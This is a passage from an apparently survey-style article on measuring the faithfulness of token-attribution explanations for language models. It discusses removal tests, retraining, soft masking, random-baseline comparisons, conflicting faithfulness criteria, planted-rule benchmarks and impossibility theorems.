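Even if every method removes the same number of words, the damage doesn't necessarily cancel out when we compare methods, because removing "to" damages a sentence differently from removing "impress". Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that completely random explanations sometimes scored higher on a standard removal measure than explanations that matched the known answer.

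Kamp and colleagues found similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted the words outside the explanation or masked them. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores could also be similar because deletion and masking damage the input in similar ways.

### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to train a new model on damaged inputs so that they are familiar to it. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), in 2019 for image classifiers. An explanation method ranks the parts of every example, and the tester removes the top-ranked share from each one and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model's accuracy is much lower than the original's, the removed parts contained useful information.

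ROAR assumes that the new model needs the same information as the old one. This assumption fails when different words carry the same information. Suppose many reviews contain both "superb" and "wonderful", and the original model relies only on "superb". A faithful explanation ranks "superb" first. When "superb" is removed, the new model learns to use "wonderful" and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears to have failed.

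Andreas Madsen, Siva Reddy and others proposed a recursive version for text in 2021. It removes a small share of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new explanations for the retrained model and removes the next share. In the example, the second round would find and remove "wonderful", and accuracy would fall. The drawback is that the test now covers a series of models, but the user deploys only the first.

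Removing words can also reveal the label, a problem that Rong and colleagues identified in 2022. If an explanation method removes adjectives from positive reviews and the word "not" from negative ones, the gaps occur in different places, and a new model can learn the label from their position. A method that removed exactly the right words could then look unfaithful. ROAR also requires training a new model for each explanation method, and the recursive version requires computing new explanations at every step.

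### Soft masking and the amount of text it keeps

Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed a gentler form of removal in 2023, and in 2024 Zhao and Boxuan Shan adapted it to models that generate text. As Huang and Chan describe it, each token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping its embedding. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of random draws and has it replaced by a vector of zeros in the rest. The comprehensiveness test reverses the probabilities, so it usually removes high-scoring tokens.

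The change in the model's output is the Hellinger distance between the old probabilities $p_i$ and the new ones $p_i'$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p_i'}\big)^2}$$

It is 0 when nothing changes. If the probabilities of two possible words go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the distance is about 0.33. Let $H_0$ be the distance after all the embeddings become zero. The two measures are

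$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}$$

for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and higher is better for both. With $H_0 = 0.5$, a distance of 0.33 after removing the important tokens gives a Soft-NC of 0.66. A distance of 0.1 after keeping them gives a Soft-NS of 0.8.

It is doubtful that random masking in proportion to the scores keeps the input closer to ordinary text, as the method assumes. Each draw still keeps or erases whole tokens, and only the average over many draws is gradual. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may differ from those of any natural text. They average over 15 draws, which takes a moderate amount of computation.

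Huang and Chan also identified a more specific distortion. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less. For Llama on long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. On the uncontrolled Soft-NS, random scores came second of the eight methods with 0.132, behind Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138. Integrated gradients scored 0.089.

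Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On average, the first method keeps 1.5 words and the second keeps 1. Squaring the first method's scores gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, so it also keeps about one word. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

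When Huang and Chan controlled for the amount of text, random scores had the lowest average on sufficiency for both models they tested. But on comprehensiveness, random scores came first on one model and second on the other for SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews. In general, most methods did better than random scores only when the target was above about a half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top words badly.

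The correction equalises the expected number of words but not necessarily the amount of information, since ten function words count the same as ten adjectives. It also leaves open whether the model should recompute its attention after masking. Huang and Chan mainly let the model recompute it, but as an alternative they freeze the attention weights from the original text so that only the content of the missing tokens changes.

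### Fine-tuning a copy of the model

Zheng and colleagues avoid ROAR's repeated retraining by fine-tuning a single copy of the model on randomly masked inputs. The masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak one method's choices into the training. The procedure has two parts:

1. During fine-tuning, random masks remove up to a share $\beta$ of each input.
2. During the test, the tester removes a random part of the tokens marked as important, and never more than the share $\beta$ of the whole input.

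If the explanation marks $s$ of $n$ tokens and the tester wants to remove a share $\alpha$ of them, the share actually removed is

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

For a review of 100 words with $\beta = 0.1$, the tester can remove at most ten words. If the explanation marks 20 words and $\alpha$ is 0.8, the tester would remove 16 of them without the limit, but instead removes ten at random. A matching test removes ten of the 80 unmarked words. F-Fidelity then compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy before and after each removal.

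This assumes that the copy uses the text in much the same way as the original, and that text missing ten important words is as familiar to it as text missing ten random ones. The limit also weakens the test, because the ten important words that remain may be enough to produce the right answer. The measure counts correct answers, which breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using gold labels.

To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. Versions with less noise should rank higher. The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched this order on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, in tests that removed the important pixels. A score of −1 means the ranking is correct, and +1 means it is reversed. "Sampling only" means partial random removal without fine-tuning.

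| Original explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | Sampling only | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

F-Fidelity's advantage did not extend to text. For an LSTM on film reviews and yes/no questions, plain removal also ranked the versions almost perfectly at each cut-off, with an average of −1.00 on both. F-Fidelity was slightly worse on the film reviews, at −0.99. Either this network was robust to missing words or the noise made the ranking too easy. The experiment therefore gives no reason to fine-tune such a network.

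F-Fidelity can also estimate how many words matter. Suppose a text has five important words and the tester can remove at most five. If the explanation marks only those five, the tester removes them all. If it marks ten, including those five, the tester removes five of the ten at random, which takes out only 2.5 important words on average, so accuracy falls less. Accuracy should fall most when the explanation marks exactly the important words. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this for models whose output depends only on how many words remain at each level of importance, and which never improve when a word is removed. The phrase "never fails" breaks the second condition, because once "never" is gone, removing "fails" raises the score.

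### Models trained on missing words

Another option is to deploy the adapted model itself. In 2024, Andreas Madsen and others added masking to fine-tuning so that the model would treat masked text as normal input. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, extend the idea to pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, and the share of a text that is masked during training varies from none to all.

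Madsen and colleagues also propose a formal definition of faithfulness, relative to a chosen family of interventions, such as replacing tokens with masks. It has two conditions:

- Agreement: the explanation's scores must predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within a tolerance $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the actual change in the logit and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
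- Validity: the model's training must have included the altered inputs, or prepared the model for them explicitly.

The choice of family affects whether scores count as faithful. If the family contains only single removals, leave-one-out scores satisfy agreement exactly, because each score is the effect of one removal. If it also contains pairs, the scores of 4 and 3 for "never" and "fails" predict a fall of 7 when both words are removed. The actual fall is 1, so the tolerance would have to be at least 6. A claim of faithfulness under this definition means little unless the family and the tolerance are stated.

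Masking tests are not valid on most current chatbots, because these models are trained mainly to predict the next token in intact text. Madsen and colleagues argue that replacing a word with something unfamiliar to the model shows how the model extrapolates, not what role the word played. They regard the tests' invalidity on these models as a fault of the standard training recipe.

Training on masks removes one source of distortion but not all of them. Predictable words can still look unimportant, because a model that has learned to fill gaps infers them from their neighbours. The method also takes considerable computation, since the model has to be trained this way from the start. Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as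 much computation. This is the company's assessment of its own model.

### Comparing an explanation with random words

Without changing the model, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measure how much of a score comes merely from damaging the text. They compare each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens from the same text. If keeping the marked tokens preserves the output no better than keeping random ones, the explanation has not identified which tokens matter to the output.

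They keep the top 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and compute the share of the original score that survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ the score for the altered text and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for a prompt with no text in it. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the share is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats. Basu and Chakraborty set the limits by convention, calling an explanation faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55% and anti-faithful below 50%.

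They also compute a p-value, the probability of doing this well by luck:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random sets that do at least as well}\}}{50 + 1}$$

An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 sets has a p-value of 5/51, about 0.10. So even a 92% win rate on a single text is weak evidence, and the method is more useful for averages over many texts.

Every comparison uses two removal operators, deletion and replacement, which both keep 20% of the tokens. Deletion removes the rest, while replacement swaps them for tokens drawn from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that point to a label. Replacement preserves the text's length, but in Basu and Chakraborty's example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". They nevertheless present replacement as closer to normal input. In this example, the same two words have a win rate of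 92% with deletion and 68% with replacement.

The main experiment covers seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and up to 500 texts from each of four tasks. The tasks are classifying short film reviews (SST-2), classifying long ones (IMDB), deciding how two sentences relate (e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AG News). The table gives the average win rates of attention weights, with the rate for deletion before the slash and the rate for replacement after it. Bold marks the comparisons where only one of the two rates is above 55%, the threshold for positive evidence.

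| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | **60.6 / 52.4** | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | **57.0 / 51.1** |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | **86.4 / 42.6** | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | **52.5 / 75.3** | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
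| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | **62.2 / 53.9** | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The choice of operator, deletion or replacement, changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The win rate for gradient scores barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%, so a tester would slightly prefer attention when using deletion but reject it when using replacement.

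That case is extreme. Half of the 28 gaps are about three points or less, and the second largest is 23 points. Basu and Chakraborty's published confidence intervals extend about two to six points either way, so chance could account for part of a change like 57.0 to 51.1. The choice of operator usually matters little in these tests but occasionally matters a great deal, and the only way to find out is to try both. A third operator, which replaces the other tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, had an even larger effect for GPT-2 on SST-2. In a check on 100 texts, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with the placeholder.

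### Explanations that do worse than random

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings (seven models, four tasks and two explanation methods) had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradient scores. In several film reviews, Llama 3.1's gradient scores ranked the opening "a" first and gave little or no weight to adjectives such as "gorgeous", and the explanations beat none of the random sets.

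Half of the 18 rates lie between 45% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The lowest, 29.5%, is for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI. In a separate check on that task, GPT-2 answered about a third of the questions correctly, no better than guessing among three answers, so there may have been little reasoning to explain. The safer conclusion is that many of these explanations were no better than random, rather than systematically wrong. A reader could not detect either problem from a raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency score.

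Basu and Chakraborty show this with a side experiment in which they removed sentences from models' written reasoning instead of tokens from the input. Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on SST, but its win rate was only 20%, because removing random sentences did as much harm. The raw score and the win rate gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. The exact count depends on the researchers' decision to treat a raw score above 0.5 as favourable.

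The researchers also checked whether explanations that resemble human ones are more faithful. In e-SNLI, people had marked the words that justify each correct answer. The overlap is the number of words marked in both the explanation and the human annotation, divided by the number marked in either. If the explanation marks "gorgeous" and "a" and the people mark "gorgeous" and "seductive", the overlap is 1/3. For three models and both explanation methods, with 351 to 493 texts per setting, the correlation between overlap and win rate was never stronger than 0.04. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a weaker one remains possible. The result supports distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, but it comes from a single dataset.

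The wording of the prompt and the share of tokens the test keeps also distort the win rate. Across different wordings of GPT-2's prompt, attention's win rate on SST-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. On German texts, GPT-2's gradients did better than its attention weights, by 54.5% to 47.2%, when the test kept 10% of the tokens, but attention led by 66.6% to 42.0% when it kept half of them.

All seven models are small by current standards, and the main experiment covers only gradients and attention averaged over all layers. Basu and Chakraborty left out integrated gradients for the larger models because it needed too much memory. An appendix adds integrated gradients and LIME, but only for BERT. On SST-2, LIME did significantly better than random on 11.4% of the texts, and the other three methods did so on none. On IMDB, the plain gradient did significantly better than random on 57.4% of the texts,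 attention on 33.2%, and LIME and integrated gradients on none.

Those zeros are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. With the 100 random sets used for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts together, either no text or at least 50 texts can count as significant. A method could beat every random set in 9% of the texts, about nine times the rate expected by chance, and still appear in the table as 0%. More random sets would fix this but require more computation, and with 50 sets the test already takes about 50 times as much as a single score.

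### The deployed model or an adapted one

Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity measures whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle damaged text, whereas an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the deployed model. They add that the fine-tuning F-Fidelity requires takes hours for each dataset, while their own test takes minutes.

In an audit, results for a copy fine-tuned on masked reviews don't automatically apply to the original model. The fine-tuning could teach the copy to spread its reliance over more words, which would change the explanation the auditor wanted to check. But testing the deployed model on text with 80% of its tokens missing doesn't directly show how it handles intact text either. Comparison with random sets of words corrects for the damage only if those sets damage the text about as much as the explanation's own selection does,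 and a random set that happens to keep a readable phrase does less damage.

A tester can reduce the disagreement by running both models on the original texts. If their outputs and explanations are nearly the same, F-Fidelity's result is more likely to apply to the deployed model. A developer can avoid having two models by deploying the version trained on masks, as Madsen and colleagues do, but an auditor of someone else's chatbot can't choose which version is deployed.

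### When tokens are pieces of words

Removal tests usually work on tokens, and a tokenizer may split one word into several. Suppose it splits "unimpressive" into "un", "impress" and "ive", each with a score of 0.2, while "acting" is one token with a score of 0.3. The pieces of "unimpressive" total 0.6, but "acting" ranks first because each token is ranked separately. Removing one piece can also change a word's meaning, as when "unimpressive" loses "un" and becomes "impressive". Testers can avoid both problems by adding up the pieces' scores and removing whole words, although this favours words split into many pieces.

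The problem is greater in languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training data. Basu and Chakraborty count 1.8 times as many tokens per character for French as for English with GPT-2's tokenizer, 8.1 times for Hindi and 10.7 times for Chinese. For Llama 3, the figures are 1.3, 2.5 and 4.2. If splitting were the main problem, explanations for GPT-2 should be worst in Chinese and Hindi.

With deletion, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was 65.4% in Hindi, 57.5% in Chinese and 15.8% in French. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenisation is only one of several factors, along with the model, the dataset and the operator. The French figure is doubtful because their test of different cut-offs gives 49.0% for the same model, language and cut-off, and they don't explain the difference. Even at 49.0%, French would still be below Hindi.

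The random sets may help explain the high Hindi result. When words are split into many pieces, a random 20% of the tokens will mostly be scattered fragments. If attention tends to favour neighbouring pieces, it preserves more whole words and easily scores better than the random sets, whether or not those words were the ones that mattered. Basu and Chakraborty did not test this explanation, but a comparison with random whole words would.

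The test texts also differed between languages, so Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film reviews into French and German to control for this. GPT-2's win rate in French rose from 15.8% on the original French texts to 37.6% on the translations, while in German it fell from 52.4% to 34.1%. German was far ahead on the original texts but slightly behind on the translations, so the original gap can't be due to language or tokenisation alone.

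The operator also affected the results in other languages. In German, DeepSeek's attention weights had a win rate of 43.2% with deletion and 12.0% with replacement. In Hindi and Chinese, replacement produced no valid output for DeepSeek, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to a tokenizer failure.

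## Why do evaluations disagree, and can known answers settle it?

Two explanation methods can rank the words of a review differently for the same prediction. Two measures of faithfulness can also disagree about which explanation is better, so a user can't simply pick the method with the best score. Some researchers try to avoid both problems by planting a rule in a model's training data, so that they know in advance which words the model relies on.

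### Different rankings for the same prediction

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four attribution methods to a BERT classifier's output for one sentence of a film review. The length of the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier associated certain names with good or bad reviews would not know what to conclude from these scores.

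Such conflicts are common. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

The same paper argues that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a value function, a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, which need not agree. Leave-one-out and Shapley values, for example, gave different scores for "never fails", and both were correct. This explains many conflicts, but it doesn't help a reader who sees two heat maps both labelled "importance".

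Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) give more recent figures for six methods on BERT and ModernBERT in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They recorded the position of each method's top-scoring token across many texts, then compared the distributions using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On random sequences of 20 full stops and commas, the plain gradient's average distance from the other methods was 0.38 for BERT and 0.51 for ModernBERT. The distances between methods were much smaller on natural texts of three sentences, where the comparison covered only which sentence contained the top token. For ModernBERT, they were 0.02 to 0.03 on texts that did not mention cause and effect. Because the measure compares distributions across texts, two methods with a distance of 0 could still pick different tokens in every text.

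### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the ranking that another gives. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats attributions as predictions of how the output will change and averages the squared errors:

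$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $s$ is the model's score and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$.

Their example has four features, which we can treat as the words A, B, C and D. The model's score for the full text is 20. Removing only A lowers the score by 12, only B by 3, only C by 2 and only D by 1. With only two words left, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. The table compares three explanations on three measures. Infidelity uses single-word removals, and the other two measures use each explanation's top two words.

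| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The attributions 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any single word. But A and B score almost nothing on their own, so removing C and D, which leaves only A and B, lowers the score most. The model isn't especially odd, because adding a word never lowers its score. The example proves that reversals can happen, but doesn't show how often they do.

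*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict in practice. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and asked for a label, quotations from the text as evidence, and a short explanation. The explanation had to be in the language of the text or in English. The models chose the quotations themselves, so the quotations aren't attributions, but researchers can test them in the same way, by removing them from the text.

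For Hindi sentence pairs with Qwen, masking the quoted evidence changed 71.9% of the predictions when the explanation was in Hindi, but only 46.1% when it was in English. Keeping only the evidence preserved 25.3% of the predictions with Hindi explanations and 38.7% with English ones. The overlap with human-marked evidence rose from 0.417 to 0.467, where 1 is a perfect match. The study has 24 combinations of model, language and task, and the switch to English had these effects:

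- Comprehensiveness got worse in all 24.
- Sufficiency got better in all 24. (Banerjee and colleagues count preserved predictions, so higher is better here.)
- Overlap with human evidence rose in 16 and fell in 8.

According to the paper's abstract, the evidence became less grounded in the model's decision by both faithfulness measures, but higher sufficiency normally counts as an improvement. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the two changes together suggest the model is justifying its label after the fact, because the quotations support the label but the model would have chosen it without them.

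Together, the two results mean that predictions changed less often whichever part of the text the researchers masked. A simpler possible explanation is that asking for English makes the model's labels less sensitive to masking, even if the quotations are equally good. A comparison with random quotations of the same length would help separate these explanations.

The better match with human evidence also depended on the task. It appeared in 12 of the 16 combinations for sentence pairs and fact-checking, but in only 4 of the 8 for hate speech. In one Chinese example, Llama's Chinese explanation included a slur as evidence, but its English explanation left it out.

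### An incomplete requirement or poor measurements

Shanklin and colleagues trace disagreements between criteria to three choices. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing criteria in this way, including these four:

| Criterion | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
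|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the marked words | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the marked words | The score stays high | Average |
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | The change matches the prediction | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of words replaced | Groups with higher attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |

Combining the same errors differently can reverse a ranking. Suppose one explanation's errors on four comparisons are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and another's are 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first has the lower average error (1 versus 2), but the second has the lower worst error (2 versus 4). The definition by Madsen and colleagues depends on the worst error, because it requires every prediction to be within a tolerance.

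Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single, incompletely specified requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but highlighting a word doesn't make a precise claim. It could mean that the model needed the word, that the word was enough, or that the word mattered more than others. The evaluator has to choose one meaning and justify the choice by the explanation's purpose and any rules that apply to it.

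They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Shapley values divide up the score sensibly, but an applicant checking their records for errors needs to know how much correcting each factor would lower the score.

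Other researchers think some measures are unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for heat maps and found that the measures did not all capture the same thing.

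Both views can be right about different conflicts. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't make them agree. But when Basu and Chakraborty switched from deleting words to replacing them, one model's attention weights went from clearly beating random words to doing worse than them, and a user is unlikely to have a reason to care about one operation and not the other. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of what replaces a removed feature could be either a matter of specification or a source of measurement error.

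Their argument that the criteria share one concept also depends partly on which criteria they included. All eight judge an explanation by the outputs of a fixed model. Someone who wants an explanation to describe the steps inside the network has a different concept of faithfulness, and better comparisons won't satisfy them.

### Planting a rule and looking for it

Bastings and colleagues tested methods on models that had learned a known rule. Their procedure has five steps:

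1. They choose a rule that links certain tokens to a label.
2. They insert those tokens into copies of real texts, label the copies by the rule and add them to the real data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. They train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. They test both on new texts that all follow the rule. The model trained on the mixed data should be almost perfect, and the other should do no better than chance.
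5. They check whether each method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one new token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also put single planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not be a reliable clue.

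The models learned the rules. BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on the rule-based texts, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points for any dataset.

The next table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. Each figure averages nine published results, for three rules in each of short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

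| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's entries instead lowered its precision on BERT from 0.98 to 0.42, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. A method that did well on a simple rule could also do poorly on a harder one. For the LSTM on long reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 when one token determined the label and 0.35 when the label depended on two tokens together.

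Bastings and colleagues tested eight main versions of integrated gradients for each model. These are the average precisions for BERT:

| Output explained | Baseline | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Zeros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Logit | Mask token | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Probability | Zeros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Probability | Mask token | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The mask baseline helped only for explaining the logit, and using ten times as many steps made almost no difference. With a baseline of zeros, the results for BERT were the same as for gradient times input on all nine tests. A padding baseline did worse than either, averaging 0.36 for the logit.

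Details like these can make a method look useless. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported that gradient methods found single planted tokens in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier study's use of the mean of the entries.

These results date from 2021 and come from one training run per model, so they are poor evidence for choosing a method today. Jantsch and colleagues, for example, found that the plain gradient did worse than chance on one task with a Llama model. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so the method that did best on BERT may not do best elsewhere.

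### When there is nothing to find

Kamp and colleagues later built a test that also has a known answer, but in which no rule determines the label. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences with random labels, ten times each with different seeds. No position or token predicts the label, so across 1,000 test sequences the top-scoring token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions.

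Attribution was often uneven across positions. For the full stops and commas, the plain gradient's distance from an even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for integrated gradients. The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. A gradient method can therefore find a strong planted signal in one model and still highlight a meaningless position when there is no signal.

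The methods were not necessarily at fault, because a network trained on random labels may still respond more strongly to some positions than to others. But methods that explain the same network should then highlight the same positions, and these did not.

In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose positions differed most from those of the other methods was also the furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that unusual explanations are more likely to be unreliable. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it will also be far from them.

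Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for nearly every method, so they did not reveal the plain gradient's bias. The paper describes both as changes in the probability of the correct label. When labels are random, these changes cancel out on average for any explanation, so the test could not have detected the bias.

### Do planted rules resemble natural behaviour?

Some rules that models learn from natural data are much like planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT classifiers that largely ignored the text of a film review when the review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A method that finds planted pairs of tokens has a reasonable chance of finding such a rating.

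Planted rules are simpler than most model behaviour. A planted token is new to the model and predicts the label perfectly, whereas a real review usually contains many weak clues. Good results on planted rules therefore don't show that a method can divide credit among many words. Failures are more informative, because a method that misses a perfectly reliable token is unlikely to find subtler evidence in the same model.

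The check on the rule proves that the planted tokens are enough to determine the label, but not that the model gives no weight to the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by planting rules that contradicted a text's original label, and got very similar results.

A perfect score also doesn't mean a reader will discover the rule. When the label depends on the order of two tokens, highlighting both doesn't show that swapping them would change the prediction. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that input scores don't show a model's logic or how words interact.

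The classifiers in both studies are much smaller than current chatbots. ContextCite's prompt-injection test is closer to current use, and the tester knows the position of the instruction that causes a successful attack. But an injected instruction is another strong, isolated cause. A harder test would be to fine-tune a current model on several weak rules at once and check whether the attributions reflect how much the model uses each rule.

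### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can't reliably answer certain questions about a model, however carefully one uses the scores. Their result applies under four conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
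- The method is linear. If a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score must depend on that feature's function alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

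Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet the first two conditions.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs change by 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase from that input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, with values of 1 and −2 at $x = 1$.

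The theorem generalises this example. Let specificity be the chance that the user accepts "the output rises" when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that the user rejects it when the output falls. In the worst case over all possible models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so it does just as well. The same limit applies to other questions, such as whether the output responds to a feature at all.

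A worst case is weak evidence about typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on tabular data and images, though not on text. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing on both. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better than guessing on images.

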